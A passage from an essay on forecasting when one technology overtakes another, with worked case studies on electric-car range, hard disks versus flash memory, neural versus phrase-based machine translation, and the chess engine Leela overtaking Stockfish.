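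But Christensen probably set the requirement too low. Loveday writes that most buyers consider about 300 miles adequate, and expects range to grow more slowly for that reason. Even if Christensen's upper requirement of 150 miles had grown by 1 percent a year since 1997, it would have been under 200 miles in 2025. Christensen advised forecasters to watch how people use their cars and not to rely on what they say they want. Green Car Reports noted that four-fifths of North American cars travel less than 40 miles a day, yet this did not persuade buyers that a range of 70 or 80 miles was enough. If 300 miles is the real requirement, the median electric car had not met it by 2024.

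Buyers also care about things other than range and acceleration. Green Car Reports and Mitra both point to charging time, and Green Car Reports adds price. Horn puts the pure electric share of the US market at a little under 10 percent in 2025, seven years after the median range passed 125 miles.

Christensen expected the first successful electric vehicles to be simple, cheap and slow, perhaps cars for teenagers or delivery vans for crowded Asian cities. The Christensen Institute's *Driving Disruption* (2018) still regarded low-speed electric vehicles as the frontrunner, ahead of Tesla. Horn cites an estimate that US sales of golf carts and similar vehicles rose from $1 billion before the pandemic to $5 billion. Christensen's forecast was fairly good for electric cars as a group, but the first to meet the range requirement were expensive, fast cars rather than the kind he favoured.

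### Thirteen alternatives to the hard disk

Mark Kryder had been chief technology officer of Seagate, the world's largest maker of hard disks, and people kept asking him to review inventions that might replace them. He and Chang Soo Kim, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, compared thirteen of these inventions with the hard disk by what each might cost per terabyte in 2020.

Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, assumed that disk makers would keep raising areal density, the number of bits on each square inch of disk, by about 40 percent a year. They also assumed that developers would solve the remaining problems of every alternative. This favored the alternatives, some of which barely worked. But they took the chip industry's roadmap for lithography as a limit on how densely most of the alternatives could store data.

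They projected that a drive with two 2.5-inch disks would cost about $40 in 2020. The abstract gives its capacity as about 40 terabytes, but *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report with comments from Kryder, gives more than 14 terabytes. At the assumed growth rate of 40 percent a year, density would increase about 40-fold in eleven years. The typical 500-gigabyte drive of 2009 would then become a 20-terabyte one, which does not exactly match either figure.

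Their main finding was that it would be hard to make solid-state memories, which have no moving parts, as cheap as disks. They thought two types had the best chance. Phase-change memory stores data by using heat to switch a special glass between two states. Spin-transfer torque memory uses an electric current to reverse the magnetic direction of a tiny element. Both had small cells that might eventually hold several bits each.

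Kryder and Kim did not count flash memory, the kind already in phones and cameras, among the favourites. It cost nearly ten times as much per gigabyte as disk, and they expected it to reach technical limits before 2020. Kryder said in the news report that he was surprised that disks were likely to remain considerably cheaper than any competing technology.

### How the projections compared with 2020

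Progress in hard disks began to slow in 2010, the year after the paper came out. The slowdown started before the 2011 floods in Thailand disrupted the industry, according to DSHR's Blog, which covers the long-term storage of digital data. By 2014, storing a byte on disk cost more than seven times what it would have cost on the old trend. Industry projections at the time implied that it would cost 130 to 300 times as much as on the old trend by 2020.

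Density broke from its trend in the same way. In 2007 Kryder extended growth of 40 percent a year to about 50 terabits per square inch in 2026, which implies about 6.6 terabits in 2020. Disks had reached roughly 1 terabit per square inch by 2016. Coughlin (2019), in *Memories of Tomorrow*, put the 2019 figure at just over 1 terabit, though the slide misprints the unit as gigabits. An earlier roadmap by Kryder (2006) showed a drive with 2 terabits per square inch in 2014.

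Disk makers partly compensated by putting more disks in each drive. In 2016 Western Digital announced a 12-terabyte drive with eight disks, or 1.5 terabytes per disk. Even the lower of Kryder and Kim's two capacity figures required 7 terabytes per disk, on narrower disks.

The eleven-year projection for disk storage failed after one year, even though the cost had been falling by 30 to 40 percent a year for about thirty years. By the Vanstons' rule of thumb, that record was more than long enough to support a projection of that length.

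The cause was a physical limit known to the industry. As the magnetic regions that hold each bit shrink, ordinary heat starts to disturb them. Disk makers planned to use more stable materials and to heat each spot with a laser while writing to it. Kryder's 2006 roadmap scheduled this method for products by 2014, but in 2016 Seagate was still planning to ship its first such drives the following year. The 40 percent trend therefore depended on engineers solving a specific problem on time, and forecasters could not see this dependence in a fitted line.

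Neither of the two favoured memories displaced the hard disk. DSHR's Blog (2020) reported that the vast majority of bytes shipped were still on hard disks. Intel and Micron drew attention with 3D XPoint, a new solid-state memory that they said would be 1,000 times faster than flash. But in a storage drive, the software and connections alone took about 15 microseconds per access, and a flash drive took about 90 in total, so even a memory with no delay would have made the drive only six times faster.

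Flash makers got around the limit that Kryder and Kim had expected to stop them. They stacked layers of cells instead of continually shrinking the cells on a flat chip. This let them make the cells larger again, and larger cells could reliably hold three bits each. The lithography limit applied only to flat chips. A forecaster who sets a ceiling for a new method, including the plateau of an S-curve, has to check whether a different design would also face it.

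### A correct headline from wrong trend lines

Kryder and Kim correctly predicted that disks would still be the cheaper way to store large amounts of data in 2020, but they overestimated disks and underestimated flash. Both errors made flash look like less of a threat to disks than it was, so they did not cancel out as Christensen's did.

The forecast's main conclusion held because the starting gap was so large. To close a tenfold gap in eleven years, flash had to improve faster than disk by ln 10 / 11, or 0.21 a year on the log scale. Flash would have needed to improve by 73 percent a year if disks had improved by 40 percent, and by 36 percent if disks had improved by only 10 percent. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about both slopes and still correctly predict which technology would be cheaper.

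The correct prediction that disks would win is therefore only weak evidence for the trend lines behind it. The difference mattered to anyone who relied on the projected fall in cost, such as a library planning to keep its collections on disk for decades. DSHR's Blog warned that the slowdown greatly raised the cost of long-term storage, so the forecast failed such a library even though disks won.

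In *Storage Class Memory*, Freitas (2010) of IBM also extended trends to 2020, but reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Freitas expected solid-state storage to replace enterprise disks, the faster and more expensive drives in company data centres. Freitas also expected phase-change memory to displace flash, and wrote that flash drives "may not exist" by 2020.

Much of the disagreement came from the choice of metric. Freitas compared speed, power and floor space. He calculated that a system handling two billion operations a second would need 23,000 square feet and 22,000 kilowatts with disks, but 11 square feet and 1 kilowatt with the new memory. The cost of storing a terabyte hardly matters in such a comparison. By 2016 solid-state drives had taken over the fastest storage, according to DSHR's Blog, but they used flash rather than the new memory. Freitas had picked the right group of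 technologies but the wrong member of it, much as Christensen did with electric cars.

### Later forecasts for flash

As flash improved, its makers became more confident. DSHR's Blog (2016) quotes Siva Sivaram, an executive at the flash maker SanDisk: "Very soon flash will be cheaper than rotating media." The forecast gives no date, so nobody can show it to be wrong. If "very soon" meant within three years, it was at least premature, because in 2019 Coughlin still described disks as the most cost-effective medium for rarely used data, apart from tape and optical discs.

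A projection of shipments is easier to check. DSHR's Blog cited one in 2016 that put annual shipments within four years at 400 exabytes for flash and perhaps 800 for hard disks, or about two-thirds of the total. In 2020 the blog reported a "vast majority" of bytes on disk, which agrees with the direction of that forecast and suggests that, if anything, it was too favourable to flash. Seagate took the opposite view to SanDisk and forecast that disks would stay relevant for 20 years, according to AnandTech's *Seagate*. "Relevant" is a much easier test than "cheaper", since disks could lose most of their market and still pass it.

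The makers' arguments also show why extending the two cost lines separately is risky. Flash had already replaced disks in many laptops and desktops, so disk makers were selling fewer drives. DSHR's Blog described how lower sales could raise the cost of making each drive and leave less money for research, which would slow disk progress further and bring the crossing closer. Advocates of flash added that governments were willing to pay for new chip factories for strategic reasons. If so, the slope of the flash line would depend partly on policy, and its past slope would be a poor guide.

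### Choosing among many challengers

With thirteen alternatives to follow, a forecaster is likely to find one that looks promising even if none of them is. Suppose that each has a 10 percent chance of appearing on course to overtake disks through noise alone, and that the thirteen are independent. The chance that none does is 0.9 multiplied by itself thirteen times, or about 25 percent. The chance that at least one does is therefore

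1 − 0.9^13 ≈ 0.75

There is also a 38 percent chance that two or more look on course. To bring the chance of any false alarm back down to 10 percent, the forecaster would need a test with a false alarm rate of about 0.8 percent for each alternative.

Kryder and Kim chose their two favourites by looking at cell size and how many bits a cell might hold, not from noisy trend lines, so the 38 percent is not an estimate of the chance that they were misled. The thirteen alternatives were also not fully independent, since most faced the same lithography limit. If their results tend to rise and fall together, a false alarm is less likely, but when one occurs, several alternatives may look promising at once.

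Picking the challenger with the steepest trend also makes its predicted crossing date too early. Suppose thirteen memories all cost ten times as much as disk and have a true improvement rate of 30 percent a year, while disk improves by 10 percent. Each would catch up in about 14 years. If the estimated slopes have a standard error of 0.10 a year, the steepest will on average look 0.17 too steep. A forecaster who picks it will predict a crossing in about 7 years, half the true time, even if the trend lines were fitted correctly.

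One defence is to name a single challenger in advance and stay with it. The actual false-alarm rate is then the stated 10 percent, and later results can test the forecast cleanly. But the forecaster has a high chance of choosing the wrong challenger. Anyone who named phase-change memory in 2009 would have spent the next decade following a technology that never threatened disks on cost, and machine translation researchers also backed a losing method, syntax-based systems. Freitas and Wilcke (2008), in *Storage-class memory*, counted about ten technologies in development as possible replacements for the disk, so even a well-informed forecaster could easily have chosen the wrong one.

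Another approach is to follow whichever challenger is best at each date. This would have worked well for storage if the forecaster had used the prices of products on sale, because flash was still cheaper than the newer memories in 2016 and would have kept the lead. Laboratory results are noisier and often leave out the cost of manufacture, so using them would have made the lead more likely to pass to a memory that had just had a lucky result. Following the best challenger also produces a record line, so the leader may be a product that few people can afford, as with electric cars.

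A forecaster who predicts for a whole class of technologies doesn't have to pick the winner within it. "Solid-state storage will replace fast disks" was a better forecast than "phase-change memory will replace fast disks", though the same evidence supported both. But the forecaster must decide which measure of the class to plot. A median includes weak products that makers may soon abandon, and it shifts when new products arrive. Many of the short-range electric cars that held down the median range before 2017 existed largely because California required carmakers to sell them.

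Whether to forecast a class of technologies or a single one depends on the decision at hand. A maker of fast disks in 2010 needed to know that some solid-state product would probably take its customers, so a forecast for the class was enough. A company about to build a factory for phase-change memory needed a forecast for that one technology, and could learn very little from the good prospects of solid-state storage in general.

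## Machine translation: one data point before the crossing

Kryder and Kim could choose from thirteen possible successors to the hard disk. A forecaster who followed one leading machine translation laboratory in 2014 would have seen only one challenger, and a different method overtook it two years later.

The laboratory is at the University of Edinburgh, which regularly enters the annual contest at WMT, a machine translation conference. The laboratory's established method was *phrase-based* translation. A phrase-based system learns translations of short phrases from millions of human-translated sentences, then joins phrases together using statistics about which word sequences are common in the target language. It often puts distant words in the wrong order. *Syntax-based* systems also learn from translated text, but they match pieces of grammatical structure, which helps them move a German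 verb to the end of its clause. A *neural* system is a single trained network. One part turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and another writes the translation word by word, using the whole source sentence and everything written so far.

Researchers usually compare such systems by their BLEU score, which measures how much the output overlaps with a human reference translation. A program finds the fraction of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If these fractions are p₁ to p₄, the score is

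BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁·p₂·p₃·p₄)^(1/4)

where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is smaller. A good translation can score badly if it uses different words. Sennrich (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation*, a talk by an Edinburgh researcher, gives the sentence "The indoor temperature is very pleasant", with the reference "Das Raumklima ist sehr angenehm". The equally correct "Die Innentemperatur ist sehr angenehm" shares only three of its five words.

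### The Edinburgh series

WMT tests systems on new news articles every year, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. In the talk *Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich (2016) therefore compared English-to-German systems from several years on the 2013 test set. The 2018 talk of the same title added the neural score for 2017.

| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
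| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| 2017 | – | – | 26.0 |

According to its title, the chart shows Edinburgh's results, but the 2015 neural system is credited in a note to the University of Montréal. In July 2016, Sennrich had shown an earlier version without that point, in which Edinburgh's neural line was a single score, already above the other two lines.

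Using one test set for all years also has a drawback. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) explain in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* that teams may use test sets from earlier years to develop their systems, so systems from 2014 onward may have had some advantage on the 2013 articles.

### Forecasting from each year in turn

At the end of 2013, each statistical method had only one score, so there was no slope to extend. A year later, phrase-based translation had gained 0.6 points and syntax-based translation 0.8. The gap of 0.7 points was closing by 0.2 a year, so the lines would meet in 3.5 years. On a logarithmic scale, they would meet in 3.0 years.

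Two points per line are too few to calculate an interval from scatter, but the rounding of the scores alone made this forecast weak. Each score could be off by up to 0.05, and the closing rate depends on four of them, so it could be anything from zero to 0.4 a year. At the fastest rate the lines would cross in 1.5 years, and at a rate of zero they would never cross.

The lines crossed within a year. In 2015 the syntax-based system gained 1.8 points and led by 1.2. One likely reason is that the team had concentrated on English-to-German that year, among other things, as *Edinburgh's Syntax-Based Systems at WMT 2015* (Williams, Sennrich and colleagues, 2015) reports. The forecaster would have been right that the challenger would overtake the incumbent, but it did so much sooner than projected and kept the lead for only a year.

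At the end of 2015 the neural line had only one score, 3.1 points below the syntax-based system's, so it had no slope to extend. A forecaster could have assumed that neural translation would gain 1.8 points a year, the largest yearly gain on the chart so far, and that syntax-based translation would keep gaining its average of 1.3. At those rates, neural translation would have taken just over six years to catch up. It took one year, because the neural score rose by 5.8 points.

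The neural line had no slope until then. Extending it by a year gives 30.5 for 2017, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives 32.3. The actual score was 26.0, a gain of 1.3 over 2016. Part of the error arose because the two scores came from different laboratories, and part because the first score was dated a year too late. Jean, Firat and colleagues (2015) explain in *Montreal Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT’15* that they had built their English-to-German system earlier than their others, using only the 2014 data. Moving that score to 2014 halves the slope and lowers the forecast for 2017 to 27.6.

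A trend line through the whole field's best scores, regardless of method, would have done better than any of these. In the July 2016 talk *Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich (2016) cited earlier work that compared the best English-to-German system of 2007 with a 2014 system on the same test set. The BLEU score rose from 14.6 to 23.6, about 1.3 points a year. Adding 1.3 a year to Edinburgh's best score of 2014 gives 23.5 for 2016 and 24.8 for 2017, each about 1.2 too low. This comparison is rough, since a BLEU point on the 2007 articles may not equal one on the 2013 articles. As the Vanstons warned, though, such a trend could not have shown that the winning method would be neural.

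### Results from other laboratories

A forecaster who also read results from outside Edinburgh would have seen neural systems ahead much sooner. In December 2014, *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation* (Jean, Cho and colleagues, 2014) reported 21.6 BLEU from English to German on the 2014 test set, compared with 20.7 for the best earlier result. From English to French, its system scored 37.2 and another team's neural system scored 37.5, while the best phrase-based system scored 37.0.

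The Montréal team then entered WMT in September 2015. Its English-to-German system scored 24.8 BLEU, the highest among the eleven teams that used only the supplied training data, and human judges placed it joint first of sixteen systems. Edinburgh's syntax-based system scored 24.4 on the same articles, according to Sennrich's July talk. In a separate 2015 contest on translating TED talks into German, the winner was a neural system that scored 30.9 BLEU, and the runner-up scored 26.2, according to *Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Cho and Manning, 2016).

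Neural translation therefore overtook its rivals in December 2014, September 2015 or 2016, depending on the test set and the systems compared. Pooling the results would have given a warning more than a year before Edinburgh's chart did, but only after neural systems had already caught up, so it would not have been a forecast. The early results were also too close together in time to give a useful slope.

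Trying to fit one anyway would have run into several problems with comparability:

- *Different articles.* Montréal's English-to-German system scored 21.6 on the 2014 test set and 24.8 on the 2015 one. A forecaster who plotted both would have found an improvement of 3.2 points a year in a system that had hardly changed.
- *Different numbers of networks.* Teams often average the predictions of several networks, called an ensemble. In the December 2014 paper, the most basic single network scored 16.5 on the German task. Better handling of rare words and further training raised this to 19.4, and an ensemble of eight reached 21.6.
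- *Different scoring rules.* Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, scored one phrase-based system at 26.6 under one convention and 28.2 under another, which ignores capital letters and splits text into words differently.

Each of these differences is larger than most of the yearly gains in Edinburgh's series. The second difference may also affect the only neural score from before the crossing. Montréal's single networks scored 19.0 to 19.4 on a development set that combined the 2012 and 2013 articles, and its ensemble scored 21.1, so the 18.9 on Sennrich's chart looks like the score of a single network. If the chart had used the ensemble's score instead, neural translation would probably have been about level with phrase-based translation in 2015 and only about a point behind the syntax-based system.

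Plotting the gap between two methods on the same articles is safer, because a harder test set lowers both scores. Neural translation led the best earlier result by 0.9 points in December 2014, and it led Edinburgh's syntax-based system by 0.4 in 2015 and 3.6 in 2016. The systems still come from different laboratories, and the first gap is measured against a different rival from the other two. A forecaster using these gaps would have had reason to take neural translation seriously at the end of 2014, but not to expect its lead to widen suddenly in 2016.

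### What produced the jump

*Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) describes two main changes. The first was to split rare words into *subword units*. Earlier neural systems had a fixed vocabulary, often of 30,000 to 80,000 words, and could not produce any others. This was a serious handicap for German, which forms new compounds freely. A system with the pieces of "Handgepäckgebühr" (a fee for hand luggage) in its vocabulary can assemble the word even if it never appeared in the training data.

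The second change was *back-translation*, which lets a neural system learn from text that nobody has translated. The team translated German news articles into English by machine and trained the English-to-German system on the pairs. The English contained errors, but the German, which the system was learning to write, was genuine. Phrase-based systems had long used untranslated text to learn which word sequences are common, so back-translation removed one of their advantages.

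Sennrich's July talk shows what each step added on the 2015 test set:

| System | BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neural baseline | 22.0 | – |
| With subword units | 22.8 | 0.8 |
| With back-translated text as well | 25.7 | 2.9 |
| Ensemble of four such networks | 26.5 | 0.8 |
| Edinburgh's syntax-based system | 24.4 | – |

The networks needed back-translation to beat the syntax-based system. According to the 2018 talk, an ensemble of four networks without it scored 23.6, which was still too low. The gain measured for each change depends on the order in which the team added the changes, so another order might divide the credit differently.

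The 2018 talk dates both methods to 2015. A forecaster who knew of them at the end of that year had much better evidence than a trend line with one data point.

There was no comparable jump the next year. *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reports gains of 2.2 to 5 BLEU over that year's baseline systems from deeper networks and other changes. Adding such gains to the previous year's best score would have overstated progress, since the improvement on the 2013 articles was only 1.3 BLEU.

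### BLEU and human judgment

WMT treats human judgment, not BLEU, as its official result. Bojar and colleagues report that 150 annotators from 33 research groups took part in 2016. For each source sentence, an annotator saw a reference translation and up to five anonymous outputs, and ranked the outputs from best to worst. The organisers turned these rankings into 569,287 comparisons between pairs of systems and used them to calculate an overall order.

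For English to German, Edinburgh's neural system came first in both BLEU and the judges' ranking, so the crossing in Sennrich's chart did not depend on BLEU. Further down the list, the two measures differed sharply. A commercial system from the company PROMT used the oldest approach, in which people write dictionaries and grammar rules by hand. It scored only 23.4 BLEU, yet judges placed it in the same group as systems that scored 29 to 30.6, and above Edinburgh's phrase-based system, which scored 28.4.

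| English to German, 2016 | BLEU | Human rank |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh neural | 34.2 | 1 |
| Edinburgh syntax-based | 30.6 | 3 |
| Cambridge | 30.6 | 5–10 |
| PROMT rule-based | 23.4 | 5–10 |
| Edinburgh phrase-based | 28.4 | 13–14 |

On a BLEU chart, the phrase-based method had therefore overtaken this rule-based system by five points, but the judges did not rate Edinburgh's phrase-based system above it. From English to Russian, the rule-based system scored 22.3 BLEU and Edinburgh's neural system 26.0, but WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016) names the rule-based system as the winner by a wide margin. A likely reason is that hand-written rules often produce correct sentences that differ from the reference translation, while developers tune statistical systems to raise BLEU.

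BLEU and human judges also ranked neural and phrase-based translation systems differently. From Romanian to English, Edinburgh's phrase-based system scored 35.2 BLEU and its neural system 33.9, but the judges preferred the neural system. The year before, BLEU had instead favored the neural system. Montréal's neural English-to-Czech system ranked first by BLEU among the teams using only the supplied data, but judges placed it fourth of eight systems in a field that also included online services.

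Human judgment, too, can be measured in more than one way. In 2016 WMT also asked people to score how fluent each English translation was and, separately, how well it preserved the meaning. Sennrich's 2018 talk compares Edinburgh's neural system with an online statistical service on translations from four languages. The neural system was more fluent in all four, by 13 percent on average. On meaning its average lead was only 1 percent, and it was behind for Romanian and Russian. A forecaster would therefore have dated the crossing to 2016 at the latest for fluency, but later for accuracy in some languages.

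### The crossing by amount of training text

One translation method can also overtake another as the amount of training text grows. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained English-to-Spanish systems on samples ranging from 0.4 million to 386 million English words, each twice as large as the one before. They trained the phrase-based system both with and without an extra language model, a set of statistics about Spanish word sequences from another 2 billion words of text.

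| Training text, million words | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with extra language model | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 22.2 | 26.9 | 18.2 |
| 12 | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96 | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 193 | 27.8 | 30.1 | 30.3 |

With the smallest sample, the neural system wrote fluent Spanish that had nothing to do with the source sentence. According to Koehn and Knowles, it overtook the plain phrase-based system at about 15 million words, but needed roughly 150 million to overtake the version with the extra language model. The crossing point therefore differs by a factor of ten depending on whether the older system includes that model.

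The first of these was predictable, unlike the crossing in time. Suppose a forecaster had seen scores for only the five smallest samples, up to 6 million words. Straight lines fitted to those scores against the logarithm of sample size rise 4.1 points per doubling for the neural system and 1.5 for the phrase-based one. The lines meet at about 16 million words, almost exactly where the actual crossing occurred. One team had tested both methods on the same articles under the same conditions, and the forecast extended less than one and a half doublings beyond the data.

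The same procedure predicts that the neural system will overtake the stronger phrase-based system at 49 million words, about a third of the true figure. That forecast reached three doublings ahead, and the neural curve flattened over that range, gaining only 0.8 points in the last doubling. With just the three smallest samples, even the forecast for the plain phrase-based system is poor, at under 7 million words.

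We cannot work out a date from a crossing at 15 million words. The German–English texts that Bojar and colleagues list for WMT 2016 contain about 118 million English words, far more than the neural system needed to beat the plain phrase-based one in Spanish. By 2016 researchers lacked methods for using the text, and new methods kept moving the crossing.

Sennrich and Zhang showed how far the crossing could move by translating TED talks from German to English with training sets of 0.1 to 3.2 million words. A neural system with settings much like Koehn and Knowles's lost to the phrase-based system at every size, but a version tuned for small amounts of text, with a smaller subword vocabulary and stronger safeguards against memorising the training examples, always won. It led by 6.2 points at 3.2 million words but by only 0.7 at 0.1 million, so the exact location of the new crossing is uncertain.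 They gave the phrase-based system no extra language model because they reasoned that neural systems could now use untranslated text too.

The quality of the training text matters as well as the amount. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, started with German-to-English systems that scored 27.2 for neural and 24.0 for statistical translation. They then added unfiltered web text, which included misaligned and untranslated sentences. When the added text was a fifth the size of the original, the neural lead shrank to 0.3 points. At half the size, the statistical system was back ahead by 3.9 points, and at equal size it led by 25.2 to 17.3.

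## Chess engines: a straight line through a curve that was flattening

In 2018, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) was challenging Stockfish, the reigning computer champion. Forecasters had far more data than in machine translation in 2015, when there was only one neural score to work with, because volunteers kept testing new versions of Leela and posting the ratings. The forecasts that gave a date for Leela to overtake Stockfish were still off by six to eleven months.

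### Elo ratings and the two engines

Chess players measure strength in *Elo* points, and only the differences between ratings mean anything. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 760 points gives nearly 99 percent. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. Elo is therefore a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster can fit a straight line directly to the ratings.

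Both programs looked ahead through possible moves, but they judged the resulting positions differently. In 2018 Stockfish used a formula that programmers had written and tuned by hand, with points for things like extra pieces and a safe king. The formula was quick to calculate, so Stockfish could search deeply. Leela used a large neural network that estimated the likely result from a position and gave a probability for each move. The network started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself on volunteers' computers. It was slow to run. *Leela ID 20755 Tests Complete* (Cscuile, 2018) reports that Stockfish examined 863 positions for every one Leela examined.

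Leela's programmers wanted to reproduce AlphaZero, a self-taught program from Google DeepMind. In December 2017 AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Forecasters therefore had evidence besides the trend line that this kind of program could pass Stockfish, although AlphaZero ran on Google's own specialised chips.

### Forecasts from the spring and summer of 2018

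In late March 2018, Leela's rating was about 1,500 and rising fast. In the TalkChess thread *LCZero*, Laskos extended the trend to 2,750 by 20 April. In the Chess.com discussion *Leela Zero (Stockfish without human knowledge), like Alpha 0*, drmrboss projected the same rating from a gain of 50 points a day. Another member replied that the learning curve would flatten and that larger networks would slow the program down.

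On 27 April the TalkChess user duncan extended Leela's trend line to Stockfish's rating. Leela had risen from 2,552 on 14 April to 2,803 on 26 April, a gain of 251 points in 12 days, or about 21 a day. Stockfish was 760 points higher, at 3,563, so at that rate Leela would catch up in about five weeks. That meant the beginning of June, "just maybe", unless progress slowed.

The forecast depended almost entirely on Leela's rating continuing to rise at the same rate. If each of the two ratings had been wrong by 20 points, the predicted crossing would have moved by about a week either way. Holding Stockfish's rating fixed also made little difference, since AlwaysHasIt's *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)* puts the next version of Stockfish only 20 points higher.

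By 3 June Leela's rating had reached 3,121, a gain of 318 points in 38 days, or about 8 a day. The user duncan moved the predicted crossing to the beginning of August, and another user called the whole exercise nonsense. On 3 August, Fox (2018), in *Leela Rising (my post from Chess.com)*, reported projections that Leela would overtake Stockfish 9 around November. Fox, who had written a chess engine, also predicted that by 2028 a conventional engine might well be the stronger one again. Fox argued that networks might stop improving, while the programmers of conventional engines would at last have a better player to learn from.

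Many people thought Leela would never get that far. In March the user lucasart wrote in the thread *LCZero Elo* (2018) that progress was starting to stall at around 1,500 and that 3,400 within a year was out of the question. Only 3 of the 39 voters in the thread's poll expected Leela to pass 3,400 in the next 12 months. Dann Corbit, in *TCEC Season 12 with Stockfish Zero aka Leela Chess Zero*, thought progress was "clearly flattening out". In late May the user Milos argued that a planned larger network would not help, because the loss of speed would outweigh the better evaluation. Robert Pope thought it was hype to say that Leela would make Stockfish obsolete by 2019. He thought it might either stall well below Stockfish or surpass it in some respects.

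The three optimists in the poll were right. AlwaysHasIt's list gives 3,434 for the network that played in a championship final in February 2019.

### What happened in tournaments

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) runs engines on powerful computers with long thinking times. Each season ends with the superfinal, a 100-game match between the two best engines. Leela first entered in April 2018, the month of duncan's first forecast, and finished last in the lowest division. It lost 25 of its 28 games, and its only win came when the opponent crashed. In August it won that division. By February 2019 it had reached the superfinal, where it lost to Stockfish by one point, and in May 2019 it won its first title.

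| Superfinal | Leela | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Season 14, February 2019 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Season 15, May 2019 | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| Season 17, April 2020 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| Season 18, July 2020 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Season 19, October 2020 | 45.5 | 54.5 |

Stockfish also won season 16, in 2019, against another neural-network engine, after Leela had missed the superfinal by half a point.

Most of these results are close enough that luck could explain them. In the May 2019 match, Leela won 14 games, lost 7 and drew 79. With that many draws, the standard error of the score is about 2.3 points, so Leela finished 1.5 standard errors above an even score. Across the first four matches in the table, Leela scored 202 points out of 400, with a standard error of about 5. From early 2019 to the middle of 2020, the two engines were level as far as anyone could measure. Any crossing date is therefore partly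 a convention, and the first title is the most obvious choice.

| Forecast | Predicted crossing | Error against May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| duncan, April 2018 | early June 2018 | 11 months early |
| duncan, June 2018 | early August 2018 | 9 months early |
| Projections that Fox reported, August 2018 | November 2018 | 6 months early |

Using the near-tie of February 2019 instead reduces each error by three months. The later forecasts look better partly because they were made closer to the event, but they also improved relative to the wait each one predicted. The actual wait was about eleven times as long as duncan first forecast, about six times as long as the June update forecast, and about three times as long as the projections Fox reported.

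In July 2018, the forecasting site Metaculus (2018) opened a question on when Leela or another self-learning engine would win the world computer chess title. The question attracted 91 forecasters and was resolved on 6 June 2019, shortly after Leela won. A title is a better event to forecast than a rating because nobody has to decide which rating list to trust, but it also depends on which engines enter and on chance over a hundred games.

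### Fitting a curve that flattens

Since Leela's progress was slowing, a curve that bends ought to have done better than a straight line. Two ratings, which are all that duncan used, cannot show a bend. But a longer series was available by the end of March. In the *LCZero Elo* thread, the tester CMCanavessi had posted ratings for eleven generations of Leela, from 369 for generation 4 to 1,632 for generation 33. Early generations had gained about 100 points each, and later ones about 24. A simple curve with a ceiling is

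R(g) = L − A·e^(−k·g)

where R is the rating of generation g, L is the ceiling, A sets how far below it the curve starts and k how quickly the gap closes. The best fit to the eleven ratings has a ceiling of about 1,650, which generation 33 had almost reached. Even allowing for the scatter, the ceiling comes out below 1,900. A forecaster who trusted this curve would have concluded that Leela would never come near Stockfish.

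Within two months, the *CCRL 40/40 Rating List* (2018) rated Leela at 2,651 points after 1,000 games, a thousand points above the fitted ceiling. (CCRL is a team of volunteers who test engines under standard conditions.) Only the progress of one small network had flattened. Leela's programmers then replaced it with larger networks, each with room to improve further. The early network had 6 blocks of layers, its successor had 15 by May, and by September testers were rating one with 20, the size that Milos had expected to bring no improvement. Flash memory had similarly passed its predicted limit when makers changed the design to which the limit applied.

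Some of the apparent flattening on the project's public graph came from a bug, since fixed, that had hidden a gain of about 300 points on Leela's own scale, according to a reply in *LCZero update (2)*. Leela also had real setbacks. In April, Laskos played successive networks against the same opponent on a slow computer and measured a drop of about 140 points over ten versions.

By June, duncan's series had three ratings, just enough to fit the same curve with days in place of generations. The curve passes exactly through all three and levels off at about 3,210, about 350 points below Stockfish, so it predicts no crossing. The straight line predicted the crossing nine months too early.

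A curve can also flatten without having a ceiling. Suppose Leela's rating rises with the logarithm of its training time, so that each doubling of the time adds the same number of points. If we take early March as the start of training, the curve through the two April ratings reaches Stockfish in late June 2018, less than four weeks after the straight line does. An earlier start date makes the curve flatten more gently and the forecast worse. With the June rating included, the curve reaches Stockfish in mid-August, about two weeks after duncan's revised date.

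So fitting a flattening curve would hardly have helped in April. To catch up with Stockfish in May 2019, Leela had to gain an average of about 2 points a day from then on, a tenth of its recent rate, and the ratings gave no reason to expect that rate. The forecaster's best evidence against a low ceiling for Leela was AlphaZero, which had already passed Stockfish 8 with the same method. Together with the expectation of slower progress, it supported a vague forecast of "probably, but well after June", which was closer to what happened than any of the fitted curves.

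### Self-play ratings, rating lists and matches

Three kinds of figure circulated in 2018, all in Elo points, and forecasters often moved between them.

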